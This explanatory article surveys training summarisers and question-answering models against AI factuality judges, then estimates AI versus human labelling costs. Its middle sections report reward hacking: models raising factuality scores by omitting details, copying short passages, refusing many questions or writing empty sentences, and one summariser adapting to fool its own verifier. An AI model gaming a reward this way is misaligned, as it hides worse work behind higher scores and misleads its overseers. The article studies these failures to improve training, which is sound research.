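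No people checked the trained summarisers' output, but the Bristol researchers had ChatGPT look for errors in summaries from before and after training. It found more error-free summaries after training for every model, and mostly fewer errors in names and dates, relationships and quantities. This is better evidence of a real gain than the FactCC scores, because a prompted language model works differently from the metrics that made the labels. In Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, harmless edits and added phrases affected GPT-4o-mini much less than AlignScore or SummaC. Its main weakness was that it relied on its own knowledge. It scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source was accurate, but in 3.1% when the source had been altered to contradict well-known facts and the unsupported summary was the true one.

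The results were less favourable when GPT-4o-mini judged overall quality on 500 articles or posts from each dataset. These are the percentages of comparisons won by summarisers trained on agreed labels:

| Dataset and model | Against the model before training | Against human preferences | Against the beam-search rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, BART | 51.4 | – | 52.0 |
| XSum, GPT-J | 44.2 | – | 80.0 |
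| XSum, Llama | 42.0 | – | 54.0 |
| XSum, DeepSeek | 39.0 | – | 52.4 |
| Reddit, BART | 47.2 | 40.4 | 54.8 |
| Reddit, GPT-J | 46.8 | 42.8 | 61.6 |
| Reddit, Llama | 43.4 | 39.2 | 74.6 |
| Reddit, DeepSeek | 40.8 | – | 58.6 |

The new summaries lost to those from before training in seven of eight cases. With 500 comparisons, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, so five of the losses are too large to attribute to chance. The new summaries also lost in every case to those from summarisers trained on human preferences. The prompt should, if anything, have helped them, because it instructed GPT-4o-mini to choose the more faithful summary if neither was good.

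The trade-off was worst for Llama and DeepSeek. Their AlignScores rose by less than three points, but GPT-4o-mini chose their original summaries in 57% to 61% of comparisons.

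## Summaries that please the judge by saying less

One way a summariser can raise its factuality score while getting worse is to leave things out. Here are two more summaries of the Harwick article:

- Short: Harwick town council voted on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library for repairs.
- Full: Harwick's Elm Street library will close for six months for repairs costing £340,000, and readers can use the Mill Road branch in the meantime.

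The short summary copies the article's first sentence word for word. It omits the cost, the length of the closure and the other branch. But the article supports everything in both summaries, so a perfect factuality judge would give both full marks.

Training can even reward the short summary more than the full one. If the summariser gets the cost wrong one time in ten and the judge always notices, the full version earns 0.9 on average, while the copied sentence always earns 1. A real judge may also be less certain about a sentence that combines three facts than about an exact copy. Lost detail may be one reason why, in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, GPT-4o-mini preferred most models' summaries from before training, even though training had raised the models' AlignScores.

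### An entailment model as the reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, tested how far this happens when the reward measures only support. (The direct reward in Google's Reddit test was a rating of overall quality.) Their judge was an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, which gives the whole summary a single probability of support, $p$. The reward for a finished summary is

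$$R(x, y) = (1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a T5 summariser that had learned to imitate human-written summaries, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the usual penalty for drift. Suppose a new summary raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99, which adds 0.68 to the logarithm. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty cancels that gain only when the summary is about 470 times as probable as it was in the starting model. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it does so at about 15 times.

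They trained on XSum, whose human-written summaries had also led BART to add unsupported details. Each XSum summary is the article's opening sentence, and the model sees only the rest of the article. Three people rated each of 100 summaries from each model, answering no to a question if they found even a slight fault.

| | Starting model | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
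| Supported, according to the entailment model | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% | – |
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% | 23.6% |
| Captures the main idea | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% | 62.6% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% | 30.3% |
| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 | – |
| Tokens that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% | – |

People were much stricter than the entailment model, but with the weaker penalty both rated about 30 percentage points more of the summaries as supported than before, so the gain was real. The same entailment model was much less useful as a filter. When Roit and colleagues trained a summariser only on the 60% of human-written summaries that passed the filter, the entailment model's score for the summariser's output rose from 63.9% to 74.5%, but the human rating rose only from 27.3% to 31.3%, which is within the margin of error.

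The summaries became up to 18% shorter and used more of the article's words, but they didn't copy long passages. A measure close to the average length of a copied span rose from 0.79 to 0.98 tokens. XSum encourages copying less than most news datasets do, because its inputs omit the article's opening sentence, which would often be the best one to copy.

The summariser did drop details. Roit and colleagues followed 200 articles through the training run with $\alpha = 0.2$ and picked 60 cases in which the entailment model's label for the summary had changed, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 cases the summary had lost a detail such as a place or a time, and in 13 a broader description had replaced a specific one. For example, in a summary about two astronauts, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth". Another summary described two people arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter"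 after a boy's death at a water park, but a later version said only that they had been arrested.

The human ratings couldn't measure much of this loss. One question was whether the summary captured the main idea and another was whether it avoided inessential details, so a summary could omit the grounds for an arrest and still get a yes to both. That may be the right standard for a one-sentence summary, but it would be wrong for a hospital record.

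The amount of detail lost also depends on the starting model. On Reddit posts, the entailment model already passed 94% of the starting model's summaries. Training raised this to 99% and shortened the summaries by only 4%. On XSum, a T5 with 220 million parameters collapsed in one run and wrote summaries half as long as the human-written ones, while summaries from versions with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed length only slightly. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, which makes the drift penalty more effective against them.

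### When copying takes over

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found much worse behaviour in a related task, answering questions from retrieved passages. Their reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck judged to be supported. If the checker passes a share $s_c$ of copied sentences and $s_a$ of sentences the model wrote itself, and a share $\rho$ of the answer is copied, the reward is

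$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, the checker passed 95.8% of copied sentences and 84.7% of those the model wrote itself. Copying two sentences in five therefore gives an expected reward of 0.89, and copying all of them gives 0.96. On another dataset, human labellers found errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others, so the checker isn't making a mistake when it passes copied sentences more often.

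Pham and colleagues trained this model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. They also tried adding a drift penalty or a copying penalty, and they tried DPO. All figures except length are percentages, and the last column is the share of expected short answers that the model's answers contained.

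| Training | Reward | Words in copied passages | Length in words | Refusals | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO, drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO, copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

Without a penalty, the model learned to copy a short passage and stop. The drift penalty prevented the extra copying, but the model refused more than twice as many questions as before. With the copying penalty, it refused nearly two-thirds of the questions, and most of the supported sentences it wrote rather than copied followed from the question alone. One such sentence, in answer to a question about a song, was "The song was released."

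The higher rewards didn't make the answers more useful. Across four models and five sets of questions, the drift-penalty version raised the average reward from 83.5 to 92.7, but two language-model judges preferred its answers to the original model's in only 44% and 43% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The copying-penalty version raised the average reward to 90.2, and the judges preferred its answers in 35% and 31% of comparisons.

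The human evidence is less direct, because people compared the original model and the drift-penalty version with Pham and colleagues' own method rather than with each other. That method gives credit only for supported sentences that the model didn't copy and that don't follow from the question alone. In 75 pairs each, the original won 12 and lost 22, and the drift-penalty version won 14 and lost 28. These results give no sign that the drift-penalty version was better than the original.

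Human annotators found that Pham and colleagues' method improved factuality. On 250 questions, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% before training to 24.8% after. But the test for copying checks for identical runs of five words, so a model could pass it by changing a few words in each sentence it copies.

### Rewarding detail

Another response to short answers is to pay for information. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding only the share of correct claims led to shorter, less detailed answers. They added a term that grows with the number of correct claims, $F$, out of a total of $T$:

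$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if a language model rates the answer above a reference answer and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. The last term is meant to discourage padding, which a reward for detail encourages. In an early experiment, the model could give little detail about Leon Wildes, an immigration attorney, so it added a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues report that, with all three terms, the share of correct claims rose by 23 percentage points and the number of correct claims by 23%.

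In these experiments, the model answered questions from memory and its answers were checked on the web, so the results apply to summaries only by analogy. They may also be hard to repeat. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reran the method with about a tenth of the training. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose by only 1.1 points, and the number of correct claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9.

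Of the four other methods tested on the same base model, FAITH ranked first by share of correct claims on biographies. But the model trained with it mostly wrote one-word answers, and its average number of correct claims fell from 12.0 before training to 0.4.

Even a reward meant to encourage detail can fail. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model learned to avoid errors by giving brief, uninformative answers. The researchers added a bonus for answers that a language-model judge found more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. The judge still preferred the shorter answers, possibly because the long ones contained so many errors. A reward based on the number of claims made answers longer but raised the risk of unsupported statements.

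*TrueBrief* (2026), a study of summarisation by small models, averages faithfulness and completeness scores because very short summaries can be faithful but unhelpful. As in FeedSum, the average can hide a loss in one quality when another improves.

### Pairs with similar amounts of content

VERI-DPO, the method in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, controls the amount of content when it selects training pairs. The researchers, from Vanderbilt University, used it to summarise hospital stays from patients' records. They split each summary into claims, retrieved evidence for each claim from the patient's notes, and had an 8-billion-parameter medical language model label the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the evidence.

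Llama 3.1 8B wrote eight candidate summaries for each of 2,160 prompts, 30 for each of 72 patients. Each candidate then got a score:

$$U = n_s - 3n_c - 0.5n_u + 0.25\min(n, 12) - \text{penalties}$$

The verifier's labels give the numbers of supported, contradicted and unaddressed claims, $n_s$, $n_c$ and $n_u$, which add up to $n$. The penalties are for repetition and for remarks that aren't part of the summary. Here are three invented candidates without penalties:

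| Candidate | Supported | Contradicted | Not addressed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 15 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Q | 12 | 5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| R | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 |

Two candidates form a training pair only if they meet these conditions:

- Their scores differ by at least 2.
- Their numbers of claims differ by at most six.
- In the winner, the verifier flags at most two claims as contradicted, and at most one of them with high confidence.
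- In the loser, it flags at least one claim with high confidence.

P and Q can form a pair if one of Q's flags has high confidence. R also scores better than Q, but it has 13 fewer claims, which makes it too short to pair with Q. This coverage control prevents the summariser from learning that R is better than Q when part of R's advantage comes from leaving things out. Chen and colleagues used a similar rule in their DPO experiments, where the two answers' lengths could differ by at most about 10%.

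Only 29% of the high-confidence flags are correct, and they catch 18% of contradicted claims. Since about 8% of all claims in the development data are contradicted, the verifier must also wrongly flag about 3.8% of the other claims. If its errors are independent, an 18-claim summary with five contradictions gets at least one high-confidence flag 78% of the time, but one with no contradictions still gets one 50% of the time. The last condition therefore does little to identify bad summaries. The overall score is more useful because it combines the labels on every claim, and the largest gaps between eight candidates are less likely to be due to chance.

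This left 1,513 pairs. By the verifier's count, the winning summaries averaged 0.5 contradicted claims and the losing ones 4.8, with almost the same number of claims in total. The researchers trained the summariser on these pairs with DPO. One criterion for choosing among the saved versions was that their summaries be at least 95% as long as the original model's.

The table gives results on 120 prompts from 20 other patients. One baseline was trained to imitate only the winning summaries, without using the losing ones. Another, best of eight, had the original model write eight summaries for each prompt and kept the one the verifier rated highest.

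| Method | Contradicted claims: verifier, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary: verifier, GPT-4o | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.7%, 11.6% | 15.0, 12.0 | 1,855 |
| Imitating winners | 10.1%, 10.0% | 14.4, 12.8 | 1,865 |
| Best of eight | 3.4%, 8.3% | 18.9, 14.4 | 1,900 |
| VERI-DPO | 1.9%, 6.4% | 19.1, 14.6 | 2,159 |

VERI-DPO made the summaries longer and increased the number of supported claims, so omission can't explain the drop in contradictions. Two researchers in clinical text also compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model produced each summary. Of their 100 verdicts on factuality, 56 favoured VERI-DPO and 18 the original model. On preserving important medical information, the count was 47 to 20. The raters weren't practising clinicians, but their verdicts are better evidence about lost detail than Roit and colleagues' ratings, because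 these raters were asked about it directly.

The coverage control may explain only part of the result. Without it and the penalties for repetition and stray remarks, the winning summaries in the training pairs had on average 1.6 fewer claims than the losing ones. GPT-4o judged 8.6% of the trained summariser's claims to be contradicted, compared with 7.4% with the controls, and counted 12.4 supported claims per summary, compared with 13.1. Repetition was about five times as common. But the summaries didn't become drastically shorter, and the summariser still did better than one trained on randomly chosen pairs, which had 10.2% contradicted claims and 11.6 supported claims per summary. Because the test removed several controls at once, it doesn't show how much the limit on claim counts achieves by itself.

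Dropping the conditions on flagged claims did no clear harm. Contradictions fell slightly, to 7.1%, and supported claims rose to 13.9, according to GPT-4o's labels. This fits the calculation above, in which a high-confidence flag somewhere in a summary is weak evidence against the summary.

### When the verifier is wrong

A drift penalty limits how much the summariser changes. If two summaries start out equally probable and one earns 0.1 more reward, the best trade-off between reward and penalty makes it $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times as probable as the other. That is 12 times at a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.04$, the value Pham and colleagues used, but only 1.3 times at $\beta = 0.4$. The formula is the same whether the extra reward comes from correcting a number or from omitting it, so a stronger penalty reduces useful changes along with harmful ones.

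Coverage control targets omission more directly, but it counts claims regardless of importance. A new diagnosis and a routine blood test each count as one claim, so a summary can replace the diagnosis with the blood test without changing the count. The control also applies only to the training pairs. To keep the finished summariser from writing too little, VERI-DPO relies on DPO's built-in limit on drift and on which saved version of the model is chosen.

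Neither safeguard corrects errors the verifier misses. People found unsupported statements in 39 of 100 summaries from Roit and colleagues' most factual model. In 28 of those 39, the error was a small addition, such as a name, number or job title, and the entailment model had passed most of these. One summary called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The reward did not discourage this addition, and the drift penalty favoured it if the starting model would have made it too.

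A missed error can do more harm under VERI-DPO's score than under Roit and colleagues' reward, which only fails to penalise it. If VERI-DPO's verifier wrongly labels a contradicted claim as supported, adding the claim raises the summary's score by 1, or by 1.25 if the summary has fewer than 12 claims. The score thus rewards any kind of plausible false statement that the verifier can't recognise.

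False alarms have the opposite effect. If the entailment model wrongly marks "on suspicion of manslaughter" as unsupported by the article, the summariser can get a higher reward by dropping a correct detail. Under VERI-DPO, wrongly flagging a correct claim lowers the score by four points compared with labelling it correctly, so the summariser learns to replace that kind of claim with one the verifier accepts. The coverage control doesn't prevent this because the number of claims stays the same. Such false alarms may be common. Amatya and colleagues checked 300 claims against web evidence. Among the claims on which both human annotators agreed, their automatic scorer was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

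Some evidence suggests that VERI-DPO's summariser adapted to its own verifier. On records from 1,000 patients in a newer dataset, the share of claims that the verifier judged contradicted fell by about half, from 1.9% to 0.9%, but the share that GPT-4o judged contradicted fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%. The summaries contained almost exactly as many claims as before, so coverage looked fine. GPT-4o still found at least one contradicted claim in 54% of the summaries, down from 59%, while the verifier found one in only 9%.

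## What an AI label costs

The cost of an AI label depends on the model's price per token, the length of the article and the amount of text the judge generates. Prices have fallen so far since Google's Reddit study that checking a judge's labels against human labels can now cost more than generating all of the judge's labels.

### Google's estimate from 2023

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 as the judge but priced the work at GPT-4's rates, which were $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. Their prompt averaged 830 tokens and the judge's explanation 61. With one call for each order of the two summaries, the cost of a pair in dollars was

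$$2 \times \frac{830 \times 0.03 + 61 \times 0.06}{1000} = 0.057$$

The human price is based on Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 a unit. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label cost $0.67, nearly 12 times as much as an AI label.

But this sum covers only two of the four calls. The other two resend the prompt with the explanation attached, about 891 tokens each time, and bring the cost to $0.11, a sixth of the human price. Two calls without any explanation would have cost $0.05, so written reasoning more than doubled the cost for a gain of 0.6 points in judge agreement. Averaging 16 explanations lowered agreement and, at $0.057 for each pair of calls, would have cost $0.91, more than a human label.

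Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of training annotators, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the AI judge. That setup can also require human labels. The team compared prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs that people had already labelled, and at $0.67 each those labels would have cost $2,000 to $2,700.

### The same calls at 2026 prices

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list and Anthropic's *Pricing* page gave the same rates for GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5: $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those rates, Google's two calls cost $0.0045, about a thirteenth of the 2023 figure. Labelling all 92,000 Reddit pairs would cost about $420, against $62,000 for people at the 2023 rate. (These sums assume that the judge gives its verdict at the end of its explanation, so each order takes one call.)

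News articles are longer than Reddit posts. Anthropic puts a typical 10-kilobyte web page at about 2,500 tokens, which is a reasonable size for a long article. With 400 tokens of instructions and two 100-token summaries, the prompt comes to 3,100 tokens. The table gives the cost in dollars of judging 1,000 pairs in both orders, with either Google's 61-token explanation or 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

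| Model | Price per million tokens: input, output | Reddit post, short explanation | News article, short explanation | News article, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 2023 | $30, $60 | 57 | 193 | 426 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8, $40 | 18 | 54 | 210 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4, $20 | 9.1 | 27 | 105 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3, $15 | 6.8 | 20 | 79 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2, $10 | 4.5 | 14 | 52 |
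| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10, $0.50 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 2.6 |

The Gemini price comes from Google Cloud, and the Luna price from a September price list by OpenAI. Models split text into tokens differently, so the same article can cost different amounts on two models with the same price per token.

With long reasoning, a model priced at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens costs $0.052 per pair, nearly as much as Google's original estimate. Output tokens make up three-quarters of that cost. Developers can't avoid paying for the reasoning by discarding it, at least at Google, whose output price covers "response and reasoning".

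A provider can store the start of a prompt and charge less for reusing it, which saves a larger share of the bill when the judge writes little. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs 0.05 times that price. If the instructions and article come before the summaries, the prompt with the summaries in the second order can reuse 2,900 tokens from the first. This saves about $4 per 1,000 pairs, cutting the bill from $14 to $10 with short explanations and from $52 to $48 with long ones.

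Anthropic also halves all token prices for jobs that can wait, and OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at half its normal rate for batch jobs. These discounts suit a fixed set of preference labels, but not training that uses the judge's score as the reward, because each score has to arrive before the summariser's next update.

These figures will date quickly. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 and $6 per million tokens when it was announced in June 2026. At those prices, labelling 1,000 of Google's Reddit pairs costs $2.39. Five weeks later, OpenAI cut the prices to $0.20 and $1.20, which lowered the cost to $0.48. By late September, labelling the same pairs with its successor, GPT-6 Luna, cost $0.23. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models.

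### A small scorer

AlignScore has no price per token because a developer runs it on a rented or owned GPU. Its cost depends on how many pairs the GPU can score in an hour. The 2,500-token article is split into eight chunks, so for two summaries of four sentences each, the classifier must run 64 times, on about 375 tokens each time.

The cheapest language models in the table cost $0.68 per 1,000 such pairs with short explanations. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour (an assumed price), AlignScore would cost the same per pair if it scored about 2,900 pairs an hour, or 52 readings a second. At that rate, the larger version of RoBERTa, with 355 million parameters, needs roughly 14 trillion arithmetic operations a second, a small fraction of what a current data-centre GPU can do. AlignScore should therefore be cheaper, probably by a wide margin.

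Using a free scorer instead of the cheapest language models would save only about $63 on a fixed dataset of 92,000 news pairs. The saving is larger when the judge rates every summary that the summariser writes in training. A million ratings of news summaries, with no written reasoning, would cost about $300 with the cheapest models and $6,000 with a model priced at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each rating, the costs would rise to $1,300 and $26,000.

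Scoring summaries one at a time can also save money when the judge is a language model. FeedSum had 13 summaries of each document, or 78 possible pairs. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 156 calls, whereas scoring each summary once takes 13. The resulting pair labels are less independent, though, because one wrong score can mislabel up to 12 pairs.

### People who check every sentence

Google's $0.67 pays for one quick choice between two summaries of a short post. At the same rate per word, a 1,700-word news article with two summaries would cost about $4 to label.

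Detailed annotation costs far more. Song and colleagues cite a price of over $30,000 for annotating 2,025 summaries in UniSumEval, or about $15 a summary and $30 a pair. That price covers completeness and conciseness as well as factuality, so checking factuality alone should cost less. At $15 a summary, annotating the 125,000 summaries in FeedSum would cost about $1.9 million.

### Paying for labels that go unused

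If each label costs $c$ and a developer discards a share $d$ of the pairs after judging them, each pair kept costs $c/(1-d)$. Discarding 30% raises the cost by 43%, from $0.052 to $0.075 for a news pair with long reasoning. The filter that requires two metrics to agree discarded about 30% of pairs.

FeedSum lost 31% of its summaries before any were paired. A developer can drop summaries of overlong documents without calling the judge, by measuring document length first, but can identify unusable verdicts only after calling it.

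Some labels that pass the filter are still useless. In the earlier example of a judge that is right 75% of the time, 1,000 pairs gave 455 labels, but only 180 of them correctly picked a factual summary over an unfactual one. At $0.052 a pair, the 1,000 pairs cost $52, or $0.29 for each of those 180 labels. Random errors raise the cost further, because a buyer needs 2.8 times as many labels if a fifth of them are flipped at random.

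Even so, a cheap judge can be good value if its errors are random. By the same rule, a judge with 30% random errors needs four times as many labels as one with 10%, but the cheapest models cost a twentieth as much as the $2 and $10 ones. This assumes the developer has enough articles and summaries to label.

### Checking the judge

To measure judge agreement, a developer can draw pairs at random from the training data and have people label them. If the expected agreement is $a$, the number of pairs needed to estimate it within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, is

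$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{m^2}$$

For the 78% that Google measured and a margin of error of three percentage points, this gives $3.84 \times 0.78 \times 0.22 / 0.03^2$, or 733 pairs. The table shows what this check would cost at the three prices for human labels above.

| Margin, in points | Pairs to check | Reddit posts, $0.67 a pair | News articles, $4 a pair | Detailed annotation, $30 a pair |
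|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 264 | $180 | $1,100 | $7,900 |
| 3 | 733 | $490 | $2,900 | $22,000 |
| 1 | 6,593 | $4,400 | $26,000 | $198,000 |

By comparison, 92,000 AI labels for news pairs cost about $4,800 with long reasoning from a model priced at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, or $240 with the cheapest models. A detailed check to within three points costs more than four times as much as the $4,800 set. But the number of pairs to check doesn't grow with the dataset, so the check becomes a smaller share of the total cost as the dataset gets larger.

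An overall agreement rate can hide a systematic error. Suppose the correct label depends on the date of an event in a tenth of the pairs, and the developer wants to estimate the error rate on those pairs to within five percentage points. If the developer has no prior estimate of the rate, the safe choice is $a = 0.5$, which requires 385 such pairs. A random sample would need about 3,850 pairs to include that many. If software can find the pairs that differ in a date, people need to check only 385, which at $4 each costs $1,540 instead of $15,400.

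If people check $n$ of the judge's labelled pairs and find no errors of a certain kind, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such errors is about $3/n$. With 300 pairs, that limit is about 1%.

The people checking make mistakes as well, and a larger sample doesn't remove those. If the judge is wrong on a share $e$ of pairs, the checker on a share $h$, and their errors are independent, they disagree on

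$$e(1-h) + h(1-e)$$

of them. A judge that is wrong on 15% and a checker who is wrong on 10% disagree on 22%, so a developer who took every disagreement as the judge's error would overestimate its error rate by seven points. But if both overlook the same wrong figures, the disagreement rate is too low, and the judge looks better than it is. Having two people label each pair doubles the price and gives some idea of how often checkers err, but it doesn't reveal errors that everyone misses.

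### Combining human and AI labels

Simply adding AI labels to human ones did not help in Google's study. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of label for the Reddit data. The resulting summariser beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They suggest that it might work better to collect many more AI labels than human ones, or to train on AI labels first and then collect human preferences on the improved summariser's output.

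According to Liu and colleagues, Xia and colleagues (2026) combined many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and proved that, under certain conditions, a developer can recover human preferences from the combination. Liu and colleagues don't report how much money this saves.

Their survey also covers methods for choosing which pairs to label. For a simple reward model, the information in a label is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference between the two summaries' features, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the first one wins. Since $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 when $p = 0.9$, a label on the even pair carries 2.8 times as much information if the features differ equally. Choosing the pairs with the most informative labels could work poorly for factuality, because a developer would rarely pay anyone to check two summaries that differ only in one figure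 and so have similar features.

Other methods choose who labels each pair as well. They give annotator $j$ a reliability $\beta_j$ and assume that the annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)]\big)$$

On nearly even pairs, the information in a label grows with the square of the annotator's reliability, $\beta_j$, so an annotator who is twice as reliable is worth four times the price. A person who charges $4 to label a news pair costs 76 times as much as an AI judge at $0.052, and would have to be almost nine times as reliable to be worth the extra money.

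That reasoning implies that a developer should almost never pay a person, but it relies on a formula that treats unreliability as noise. A low $\beta_j$ moves the probability towards one half and never past it, so the formula can't describe a judge that consistently prefers the worse summary. Liu and colleagues also point out that many of these methods assume an annotator is equally reliable on every subject.

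Human labels are much more useful when they go to the pairs that the judge gets wrong. Suppose the correct label depends on the day in 100 of 1,000 pairs, and the earlier judge that accepts any day gets those 100 wrong. If people label those 100 at $4 each and the judge labels the other 900 at $0.052 each, the total is about $447, compared with $4,000 for human labels on all 1,000. Every label is then correct, assuming that people get the days right. A developer who didn't know about the weakness and sent people 100 random pairs would pay the same $447 but correct only about ten of the judge's 100 wrong labels.

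People could label the pairs on which the judge's choice changes when the order of the summaries is reversed, which doesn't require such knowledge. PaLM 2 Large's choice changed on 18% of Reddit pairs, so human labels for them would add $0.12 to the average cost of a pair. This method wouldn't catch summaries that give the wrong day, because a judge that accepts any day chooses the same summary in both orders.
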